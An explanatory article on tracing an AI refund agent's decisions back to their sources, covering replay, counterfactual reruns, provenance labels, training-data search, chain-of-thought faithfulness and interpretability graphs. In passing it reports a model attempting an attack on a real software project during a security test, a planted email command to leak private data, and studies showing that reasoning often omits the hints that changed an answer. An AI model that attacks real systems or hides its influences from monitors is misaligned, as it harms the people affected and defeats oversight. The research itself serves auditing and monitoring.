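For the six items in the refund context, leave-one-out takes seven runs. If each run takes two seconds, the test takes 14 seconds with the runs done one after another, or about two seconds with all of them done at once. The shop would pay for seven runs either way. It could reserve the test for refusals, or for refunds above a certain amount, and hold the message until the results arrive.

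Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same context can lead to different decisions, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the refund model refuses 95% of the time and none of the six items has any influence. If the shop removes each item once and looks only at the decision, at least one run will end in a payment about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The shop would then blame the refusal on an item that had no effect.

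If the shop can see the probabilities, it avoids most of this problem because it can compare 0.95 with 0.94 directly. Rounding during the calculation can still change the scores slightly. Liu and colleagues found that it made scores with and without caching differ slightly, although the two should be identical in theory.

If the shop can't see the model's probabilities, it has to estimate them by repeating each run. Twenty runs of a model that refuses 95% of the time give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, far more than the effect of removing either page alone. Reliably distinguishing a refusal rate of 95% from one of 94% would take about 8,000 runs with the page and as many without it. Distinguishing 95% from 20% takes about ten of each, so a shop with a small budget should remove the two pages together.

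## How can influence be followed through many steps and earlier sessions?

To see note N's full influence on the refusal, the shop has to return to the first model call on 5 June, remove or correct the note there, and let the agent continue. Deleting the note only from the final call isn't enough, because the day count that the agent based on it stays in the context.

The new run may take a different path. Without a delivery date, the agent might look up the carrier's page again, ask the customer when the parcel arrived, or refuse without counting any days. Once one step differs, every later context differs, and soon the steps of the two runs no longer match. If the agent asks the customer a question, the replay also needs an answer that the customer never gave.

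### Keeping the recorded steps or running them again

Suppose the shop corrects N to 12 May instead of deleting it. It can make the correction in the final context and keep all the recorded steps, or make it at the start and run both model calls and both tools again. The probabilities here are invented:

| Change | Date and day count in the final context | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 May, 34 | 0.95 |
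| N corrected in the final context only | 12 May, 34 | 0.90 |
| N corrected at the start, all steps rerun | 12 May, 24 | 0.05 |
| D changed in the final context only | 2 May, 24 | 0.10 |

With the recorded steps fixed, the note seems to matter very little. That result is correct, but it covers only whether the model still relied on the note when it wrote the refusal, given everything that had happened by then. The customer would ask whether the refusal would have happened if the note had been right, which only the rerun can test. The last row shows that the two results differ because almost all of the note's influence passes through the day count.

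In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call the narrow quantity a controlled direct effect and the wide one a total effect. They also warn that an edited history can contradict a world that the original error has already changed, so the test puts the agent in a situation that no real run would produce. The second and fourth rows have a mild form of this problem, because the date and the count disagree.

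Rerunning takes a lot of compute in long runs. In a run with 200 model calls, removing one input at each call in turn and rerunning from that call onward takes 20,100 calls (200 + 199 + … + 1), not counting repeats to account for randomness. Scoring 200 items against the last decision, with the recorded steps fixed, takes about 200 passes.

Some methods partly approximate what would have followed a changed step. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's turns in a conversation but keeps the user's recorded messages, so its results depend on the assumption that the user would have written the same things anyway. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the changed steps where it can, as in programming and maths problems. For web browsing, a language model reads the altered trace and predicts the outcome without testing it.

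### Errors in the replay itself

A rerun also makes all the later random choices again. Suppose the refund agent would pay in 70% of runs with a given context, and the recorded run was a refusal. Whatever step the shop alters, the rerun will probably end in a payment, and the altered step will look like the cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) guards against this with a placebo. The software restores the run to the moment before a step, then has the same agent continue several times from a replacement action and several times from the original action. It measures the effect of the replacement as the difference between the two groups.

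*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes one step and compares how often each outcome follows. It also uses Shapley values to divide credit among interacting steps. In an artificial test where two steps had to combine, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. These values are close to correct, but the test used a small causal model with known causes and no language-model agent.

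The restored starting point can be wrong as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in an agent benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed rule for choosing each action, so any difference had to come from the environment. They started every restored copy of a snapshot with the same random seed, which fixes a program's sequence of random choices. The copies behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots had omitted the original run's position in the random sequence. Once they saved and restored that position, all 24 matched.

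Comparing these copies with each other would not have exposed the error. The shop should therefore first replay the refund run unchanged and check it against the record. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed has a reported measurement of how often such a replay matches the record. If the model runs behind an online service, an exact match may be impossible, and the shop would have to compare the outcomes of repeated runs.

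*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), examines an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted on a real software project during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the compaction summary that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools. It attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction clearly influenced the action, while the evidence about the maintainer had no visible effect.

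### Scoring the steps of a recorded run

Most attribution methods for agents keep the recorded steps and score each one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. After each one, they compute how likely the model is to take the action it took:

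gain(i) = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

The component with the largest gain is the main suspect. Within it, they score each sentence by adding two quantities. *Drop* is the fall in log-probability when they remove the sentence, and *hold* is the log-probability of the action given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the whole history up to that component. The whole-history terms cancel in the sum, which leaves

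score(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | everything up to that component except s)

A sentence therefore scores highly if the action is likely with nothing else in the context and unlikely without it.

The study built eight runs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same model for scoring. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. An earlier message, in which the user reports that an expensive laptop paid for itself, has the highest gain, and the top sentence mentions the $800 the laptop helped to earn. In another run, an email contains a planted command to send private data, and the method singles out that command.

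The top-ranked sentence was correct in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had marked it as a likely contributor. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the difference is probably two items. Qian and colleagues did not rerun the agents without the sentences to see whether their actions would change.

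Revealing components in order also favours whichever comes first. In the refund case, the policy page would get nearly all the credit for the 30-day limit if the program loaded it before the help page, and almost none if it came after. The gain measures a component's contribution in a single ordering, whereas Shapley values average that contribution over all orderings.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the same incremental method on a much larger scale, alongside leave-one-out. Their benchmark has 1,351 runs from three collections, many of them involving attacks on the agent. Each run has one labelled "primary" component, and the table shows how often each method ranked it first among the 1,349 runs they scored:

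| Behaviour to explain | Runs | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| An unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

A component's influence is harder to trace when the component is further from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled component 85% of the time when it came directly before the action, but only 37% of the time when something came between them. For ordinary tasks with something in between, it found the component 12% of the time.

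Some of these misses may not be mistakes. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the agent writes "I will now pay the bill", removing the user's request leaves the agent's restatement in place, so the payment stays likely. Leave-one-out correctly measures the request's small direct effect, while the label marks the origin of the whole chain. Rerunning the agent without the request would show the larger effect, but Chen and colleagues did not do this. A language model drafted their labels and, according to the paper, people reviewed them, but the detailed procedure describes only automatic checks and review by a second language model.

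Naming a single primary component is also crude, because different parts of an action can have different origins. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a question about the action. For the refund agent's call to the day counter, "Which rule made this necessary?" should lead to the policy page, and "Where did the first date come from?" should lead to note N.

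Their method uses small open models, so it doesn't need access to the model that acted:

1. Software writes an alternative action that omits the part in question, such as counting the days without committing to 2 May.
2. A small model reads the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative.
3. A gradient shows how strongly each word in the history affects that choice. Call this a.
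4. The software multiplies a by exp(R/τ), where R is the word's similarity to the question and τ controls how much this similarity counts.
5. It combines the word scores within each step and ranks the steps.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the full system, three small models each produce a ranking, and if they disagree, another language model chooses among their top candidates. On 1,041 test questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole run. The system took 7.4 seconds per question and Claude took 14.1, though on different hardware. Leave-one-out and ContextCite, computed with the same small models and without the question, identified the right source 32% to 45% of the time.

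The ranking changes with the question. For a fixed run and action, Liu and colleagues averaged 1/rank for the correct source, so 1 would mean it always came first. The average was 0.67 with the right question and 0.36 with a question about another aspect of the same action. GPT-5.6 drafted the ground-truth labels and people checked them, with two reviewers agreeing on 97.2% of the cases they both saw. Liu and colleagues again tested no counterfactual. They say they trace an action's basis in the visible history, not the causes inside the model, and that basis is what an employee wants when asking a question like "Where did the first date come from?"

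*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) uses a language model to read the run backwards, starting from a complaint. If the customer replies that the parcel arrived on 12 May, the software extracts the difference between that reply and the refusal, then sends it to the model with the whole trace in reverse order. The trace includes the agent's stated reasoning, which often names its sources ("According to the knowledge base …"). The model looks for the earliest step that contains the error, and another model then reads the suspected source file and proposes a correction.

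The test used 60 artificial traces of up to 16 steps. The researchers planted each fault, so the ground truth was its known location rather than a human label or a tested counterfactual. TRACE found the right step in 72.7% of traces (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%), and its top three candidates included the right step in 85%. Scoring 60 traces once cannot give 72.7%, so the figure may exclude some traces or average several attempts. TRACE would have less information to use if the refund agent's reasoning mentioned only "the delivery date" and not the note. Even if the reasoning mentioned the note, it might not match what produced the decision. The method also needs a complaint before it can start, so it can't be used to hold back a refusal.

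None of these four papers confirms its answers by changing the supposed cause and rerunning the agent, but a benchmark could. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error and lets the agent continue, which has produced 12,326 labels. Each label identifies an error that was enough to change the outcome, though inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

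### Labels that travel with the data

A more cautious approach avoids measuring influence altogether. Each item enters the run with a label naming its source, and every output inherits the labels of everything that the step read:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

These are *information-flow labels*. They come from computer security, and Wang and colleagues list Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model among the foundations of the field. With R for the database rows, the refund run gets these labels:

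| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Note N | {K} |
| The two tool requests | {M, P, F, K} |
| Day count D | {M, P, F, K} |
| Account check A | {M, P, F, K, R} |
| The refusal | {M, P, F, K, R} |

The last line lists the external sources that the lineage query found. But the labels are ready at the same moment as the refusal, without a search or a rerun, so a program can act on them. The shop could hold every refusal whose label includes an outside website until an employee has checked the date. If the program attached every label correctly, this rule catches every refusal in which data from such a website passed through the agent's steps.

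It would also catch nearly every other refusal, since the agent always needs a delivery date. The account check carries the carrier's label too, which is the same false alarm as in the forward query. Once a model has read mixed data, everything it writes gets the full set of labels, and later steps can only add more. If the agent then saves a general note about handling refunds, that note brings all five labels into the next customer's run. After a few sessions of what security researchers call *label creep*, a label can mean "everything the shop has ever read".

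The remedy is to keep mixed data away from the model that chooses actions. Wang and colleagues name CaMeL and FIDES as systems that control information flow in agents. In CaMeL, one model writes a short program from a trusted request before seeing any outside data. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and keeps a separate label for each variable. If the program needs a value from an untrusted text, a second model that can't call tools extracts it.

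The shop would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted, so the program would come from its own standing instructions. It might look like this:

| Step | Label of the result |
|---|---|
| The second model extracts the delivery date from the carrier's page | {K} |
| Code counts the days up to the date of the message | {K, M} |
| Code reads the limit from the policy page | {P} |
| The account check looks up the sender of the message | {M, R} |
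| If the count exceeds the limit, the program refuses | {K, M, P} |

The account check no longer has the carrier's label, and the refusal no longer has the labels of the help page and the database. In the last step, the interpreter has to add the labels of the condition as well as those of the text, because a refusal's text might not contain the date or the limit.

FIDES lets the model keep choosing one step at a time, but puts labelled tool results into variables. The main model receives only the variable's name and can pass it to the next tool without reading the content. If it opens the variable, the label applies to its context from then on. A separate model can also read the content and return an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted command.

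Both designs work best when the agent can act without reading much. A plan written in advance fails if the customer writes "please do what the attached letter asks", because the right actions depend on the letter. Within a single model call, the labels are also as coarse as before, so if the carrier's page listed ten parcels, the label {K} would not show which line the date came from.

### From the refusal back to the carrier's page

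Labels survive from one session to the next only if the program saves them with the notes. If it doesn't, note N enters the run of 5 June labelled as the agent's own memory, and the carrier disappears from the record.

This can change an agent's behaviour as well as its records. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented identical wrong claims to models either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to one of those other sources. If a program presents a date from an outside website as something the agent has already worked out, the agent may therefore be less likely to question it.

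To connect the sessions, the program should give each version of a note its own ID and store with it the ID of the model call that wrote it, the note's labels, and a copy or hash of the page that the call read. When a later run loads the note, the program logs the version ID. A lineage query can then cross from the graph of 5 June into the graph of the earlier session. The chain back to K has four links, each with its own kind of evidence:

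| Link | How the shop can establish it |
|---|---|
| The refusal depended on D | Rerun the final call with 24 in place of 34 |
| D came from the two dates in the request | Exact, because the day counter is ordinary code |
| The first date came from N | The dates match; rerunning the first call with a corrected note would confirm it |
| N came from K | The earlier call used K, and the saved copy of the page shows the same date |

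Even if every link holds, K may not have decided the outcome. If the carrier's page had shown 3 May, the note, the request and the day count would all have been different. But the agent would still have refused, because the count would have been 33, and only a date of 6 May or later brings it down to 30 or less. Each item in a chain can influence the next without the first influencing the last, so the shop has to test the specific correction it has in mind. If the true date is 12 May, the shop can put that date into N and rerun everything from the first call on 5 June. It needs to rerun the earlier session only if the agent might have copied a correct page wrongly.

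Wang and colleagues allow for such partly established connections. Their evidence-only view of a run shows a *candidate* link when content has flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports the claim. The carrier's page could have a candidate link to the claim that 34 days have passed.

Notes that combine several sources are harder to trace. If the agent regularly merges its notes into a customer profile, the profile inherits every label, so the labels no longer distinguish the sources of the sentence about the parcel from those of one about an old complaint. Storing sources for each sentence would avoid this. Earlier sessions also leave changes in files and databases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that in *ChainSWE*, a test with several successive bugs, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but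 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier repairs. Editing only the agent's context would not reveal this kind of influence.

Delegation raises similar problems within a single day. Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent for the delivery date and gets the reply "2 May". Wang and colleagues' scheme treats the delegation as a step and the reply as evidence, like a tool result. The refund agent's record ends at the reply. The date can be traced further back only if both agents log the same message ID and the second agent has recorded its own use of K. A full replay would also have to rerun the second agent, because a different question might have produced a different answer. If the second agent belongs to the carrier, the shop can show that the carrier supplied the date. It can find out which scan or driver's entry the date came from only if the carrier keeps such a record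 and shares it.

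## What does the record leave out about the model's knowledge and reasoning?

Even if the carrier shared its records, the shop couldn't trace everything behind the refusal. Every decision depends on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A log records what went into the model and what came out, but not how the weights affected the result.

In the invented example, the model still refused with a probability of 0.20 after the shop removed both pages. Some of that 0.20 may come from shop policies in the training data. Ablation can measure the remaining probability but can't show which training documents produced it.

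### Tracing an output to training documents

*Training-data attribution* is the search for the training documents behind an output. The most direct test would be to train the model again without one document and see whether the output changes, but training a large model costs far too much for that. *Influence functions* estimate the result with calculus instead. Let L be the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. Removing a document d from the training data changes the loss on an output y by roughly

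ΔL(y) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here n is the number of training documents. The gradients ∇L(y) and ∇L(d) show how the loss on each text would change if each weight changed slightly, and H is a matrix that shows how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the weights. If the result is positive, training on d made y more likely than it would have been without d.

For a model with 32 billion weights, H has about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training document, which takes about as much computation as training on all of them once more.

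*TRAK* (2023) presents a gradient-based method that needs less computation and tests it on a task called fact tracing. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts and keep only the facts that it gets right after this training but not before. The attribution method then has to find the training examples that caused the model to produce each fact. This is a much smaller problem than tracing a fact through all of a large model's training data.

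### Searching the training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, considered influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens and searched for matching text instead. Their system covers the complete training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and can't be made longer without losing the match.
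2. Keep the stretches that are long or contain rare words. For a response of 458 tokens, the system keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's request and the response.

The search is fast because the software sorts every position in the training data in advance, by the text that follows it. It can then find one position among 4.6 trillion by halving the list about 42 times, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The longest match for a phrase is always next to where the phrase would belong in the list, so the software needs only one lookup for each starting point in the response. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average on a server without graphics processors, and a shop could easily hold a refusal for that long.

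But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output, or as evidence for it. Suppose the refund agent ran on this model and wrote "within 30 days of delivery". Thousands of shops probably use that phrase, so removing any one of their pages from the training data would change almost nothing. The model may also have copied the phrase from the policy page P in its context. OLMoTrace would find the same matches whether or not it did, because it compares the response only with the training data.

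OLMoTrace's search also misses influence that leaves no matching words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks up a match, leaving only short fragments that appear in many documents. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source near the top. It outperformed that method on seven-token passages, which rarely contain a renamed item.

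*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matched text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only 1% in its decision. This is partly because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. But the result also illustrates a problem for the refund shop, since a word as common as "refuse" appears in too many documents to identify a particular one.

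Most users can't use the method because it needs the full training data, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish. A provider could run the search internally and give its customers the results, but outsiders couldn't check whether the search had covered all the training data.

### Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and a program can save it if the provider makes it available. The refund agent might write that the parcel arrived on 2 May, that 34 days have passed and that the limit is 30 days. This text is a declared link because it is the model's own account, but an employee could easily mistake it for a record of how the model decided.

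Researchers can test such accounts by planting an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The share of cases in which it does is the *faithfulness rate*.

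Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They showed that adding a bias to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change models' answers without the bias appearing in their reasoning. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered Claude models' reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

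Both studies came before today's reasoning models, which learn through extra training to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two early reasoning models with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with the same six types, using 300 questions from a broad knowledge test and 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs with a hint.

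| Study | Model | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

Model type and training method were better predictors of how often a model mentioned a hint than model size was. Models also mentioned hints from a user's opinion more often (53.9% of cases) than hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). The lower rate is a concern for the refund shop, because note N also reaches the model as something the agent has already worked out.

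These percentages depend heavily on how mentions are scored. In an earlier study, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the table doesn't show that reasoning became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

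It also matters which text the program saves, because a shop that saves only the final message loses most mentions of the hint. In a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of cases the hint appeared only in the thinking text. A final answer is shorter and has less room for such details, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding anything. A keyword search can also overcount acknowledgements, because it would count "the user suggests C, but I'll work it out myself" even if the model then chose C because of the suggestion.

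How often the model mentions the items that influence its decisions affects how much an employee can conclude when the reasoning doesn't mention one. Suppose a stored note about complaints influences 10% of the shop's refusals, and the reasoning mentions such a note only when it did influence the decision. If the model mentions 90% of these influences, then about 1% of refusals with no mention were still influenced by a note (0.01 / 0.91). If it mentions only 40%, the figure is about 6% (0.06 / 0.96), not much lower than the 10% the employee would assume without reading the reasoning.

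Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint was helpful. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the refund agent behaved the same way, its reasoning would be useful for finding bad notes but would rarely mention the documents that helped it.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

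According to Young's summary, Bowen Baker and colleagues argued that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly mirror the model's internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that people want to detect.

The case for reading a model's written reasoning is strongest for difficult tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task needs more steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them later. These results help produce the answer, so a person who reads them sees part of the actual process.

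The model can easily compare 34 with 30 without notes. But suppose a customer returned three of five items, paid partly with a voucher and got a discount that applies only to orders above 100 euros. The model would be much less likely to calculate the right refund without writing down the subtotals. Following a hint is easy, like the comparison, because the model only has to repeat an option. Hint tests therefore measure a situation in which the model has little need to write down its reasons.

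Lanham's experiments give the argument some support, because damaging the written steps changed the answer on some tasks. The shop could try this on the complicated refund by changing a subtotal from 62 to 26 euros in the saved reasoning and letting the model continue. If the final amount changes to match, the model was using the subtotal. If it stays the same, the model may have calculated the amount another way or corrected the error.

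But a newer model may not need written steps for a task that an earlier model could only do with them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also come too late to affect the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a study of models' internal activity, which found that they sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning.

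Another option is to compute the answer from the written steps. Qing Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into program code, which an ordinary interpreter then ran. The code certainly produced the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that code. This method would suit the refund calculation but not a decision about whether a customer's excuse is believable, because nobody can write a formula for that.

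### A graph of the model's internal steps

Researchers can also look inside the model while it processes a prompt. Most language models alternate between *attention layers*, which move information between positions in the text, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at each position. MLP layers consist of units called neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to label.

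Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers. It contains millions of units called *features*, but only about a hundred to a few hundred are active at each position, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The original model with these features in place of its MLP layers is the *replacement model*. From it, the researchers make an *attribution graph*, a map of the steps that led to one output token:

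1. Run the prompt through the original model and save where each attention layer moved information.
2. Run the replacement model on the same prompt with these attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever its results differ from the original. For this one prompt, the outputs now match exactly.
3. Choose an output token and calculate how strongly each active feature, prompt token and correction contributed to later features and to that output.
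4. Remove the nodes and links that contributed little. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features by hand and group those with similar roles.
6. Suppress some of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Each link has a strength

A = a · w

where a is how active the source is and w is the weight of its connection to the target. The strengths of all links into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph divides that input exactly among its sources. The exactness applies only to the replacement model, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original.

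Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas".

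The researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without corrections on an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. That test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The corrections hide this mismatch in the graph but don't explain it. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

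Fixing the attention patterns causes another gap. When the model chose among three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked option B because features marked B as correct. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right date, because that happened through attention.

Even so, an attribution graph might help show which source a value came from when logs can't. The links show which position information came from, though not why the model moved it. If the refund agent writes "30", the graph might show stronger links from the "30" on the policy page than from the one on the help page. Nobody has reported this test for a refund agent, and its context would be much longer than the prompts in these studies.

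An attribution graph looks a lot like a provenance graph, but the two have different contents:

| | Provenance graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A whole run, or several | One output token of one model call |
| Nodes | Recorded data, steps and responsible parties | Active features, prompt tokens, corrections and possible outputs |
| Links | What a step received or produced, and tested or judged relations | Calculated contributions inside the replacement model |
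| Model call | A single node | The subject of the whole graph |
| Access | The program around the model | The model's weights and internal activity |
| Main uncertainty | Missing records, and links that someone had to infer | Differences between the replacement and the original |

In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the refusal and the policy page are both evidence units, and the final model call is the execution unit that joins them. An attribution graph would trace the computation inside that call. It would start at the prompt tokens from the policy page and end at a token of the refusal, so software could in principle connect it to the provenance graph at both ends. The attribution graph still couldn't show where the carrier's date came from or whether the date was right.

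### What a model can report about itself

Asking the model how it reached a decision would be much simpler. Attribution graphs let researchers compare its explanation with its internal steps, at least in simple cases.

Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. The model combines these results to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, only the last digit changed, and the model answered 98. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, separately from learning to add.

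Models are better at reporting whether they know something. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, as Young notes, showed that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. A mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku may help explain how. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, but not when the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin. The model therefore has an internal signal for whether it recognises a name. This signal can fail, and the researchers connect its failures with cases in which models make up facts.

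These results suggest that some of the agent's answers about itself deserve more trust than others. If an employee asks the refund agent how sure it is that the customer's address is in Austria, its answer may reflect a real internal signal. But when asked whether it took the 30 days from the policy page or the help page, the agent can reread both pages and give a plausible answer without access to what happened when it wrote the refusal. The shop should treat this answer as a suggestion for which page to remove first in an ablation test.

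The evidence cited here on self-report comes from old models and narrow tasks. A newer model may describe its own steps more accurately, but confirming this would require checking its descriptions against incomplete measurements of those steps.

### Could internal analysis run while the agent works?

In 2025, understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic. Computing the graph was less of a problem, because the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* can compute and display one for any model that already has a trained set of replacement features. With interpretation taking hours, no shop could use the method to check a refusal before sending it.

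Research from October 2026 could shorten this work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early and could study most of them directly. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If this holds up, researchers could do without the replacement model and its corrections. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

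Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a different open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model that it selects for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which would replace some hand labelling. Another model used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and it is easy to predict that a neuron for Colorado will not respond to a random passage about cooking. In a harder test, simulating the neurons from their descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching them off.

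The number of neurons may still be a problem in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation of one token could involve a huge number of them.

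Studying neurons can also show some of the knowledge that the log leaves out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a small Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its contribution is the same each time, although the texts that activate it look like a mixture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

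They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This could help the shop see that the model was drawing on general knowledge about refunds. It wouldn't identify the training documents behind that knowledge, so it can only complement a search of the training data.

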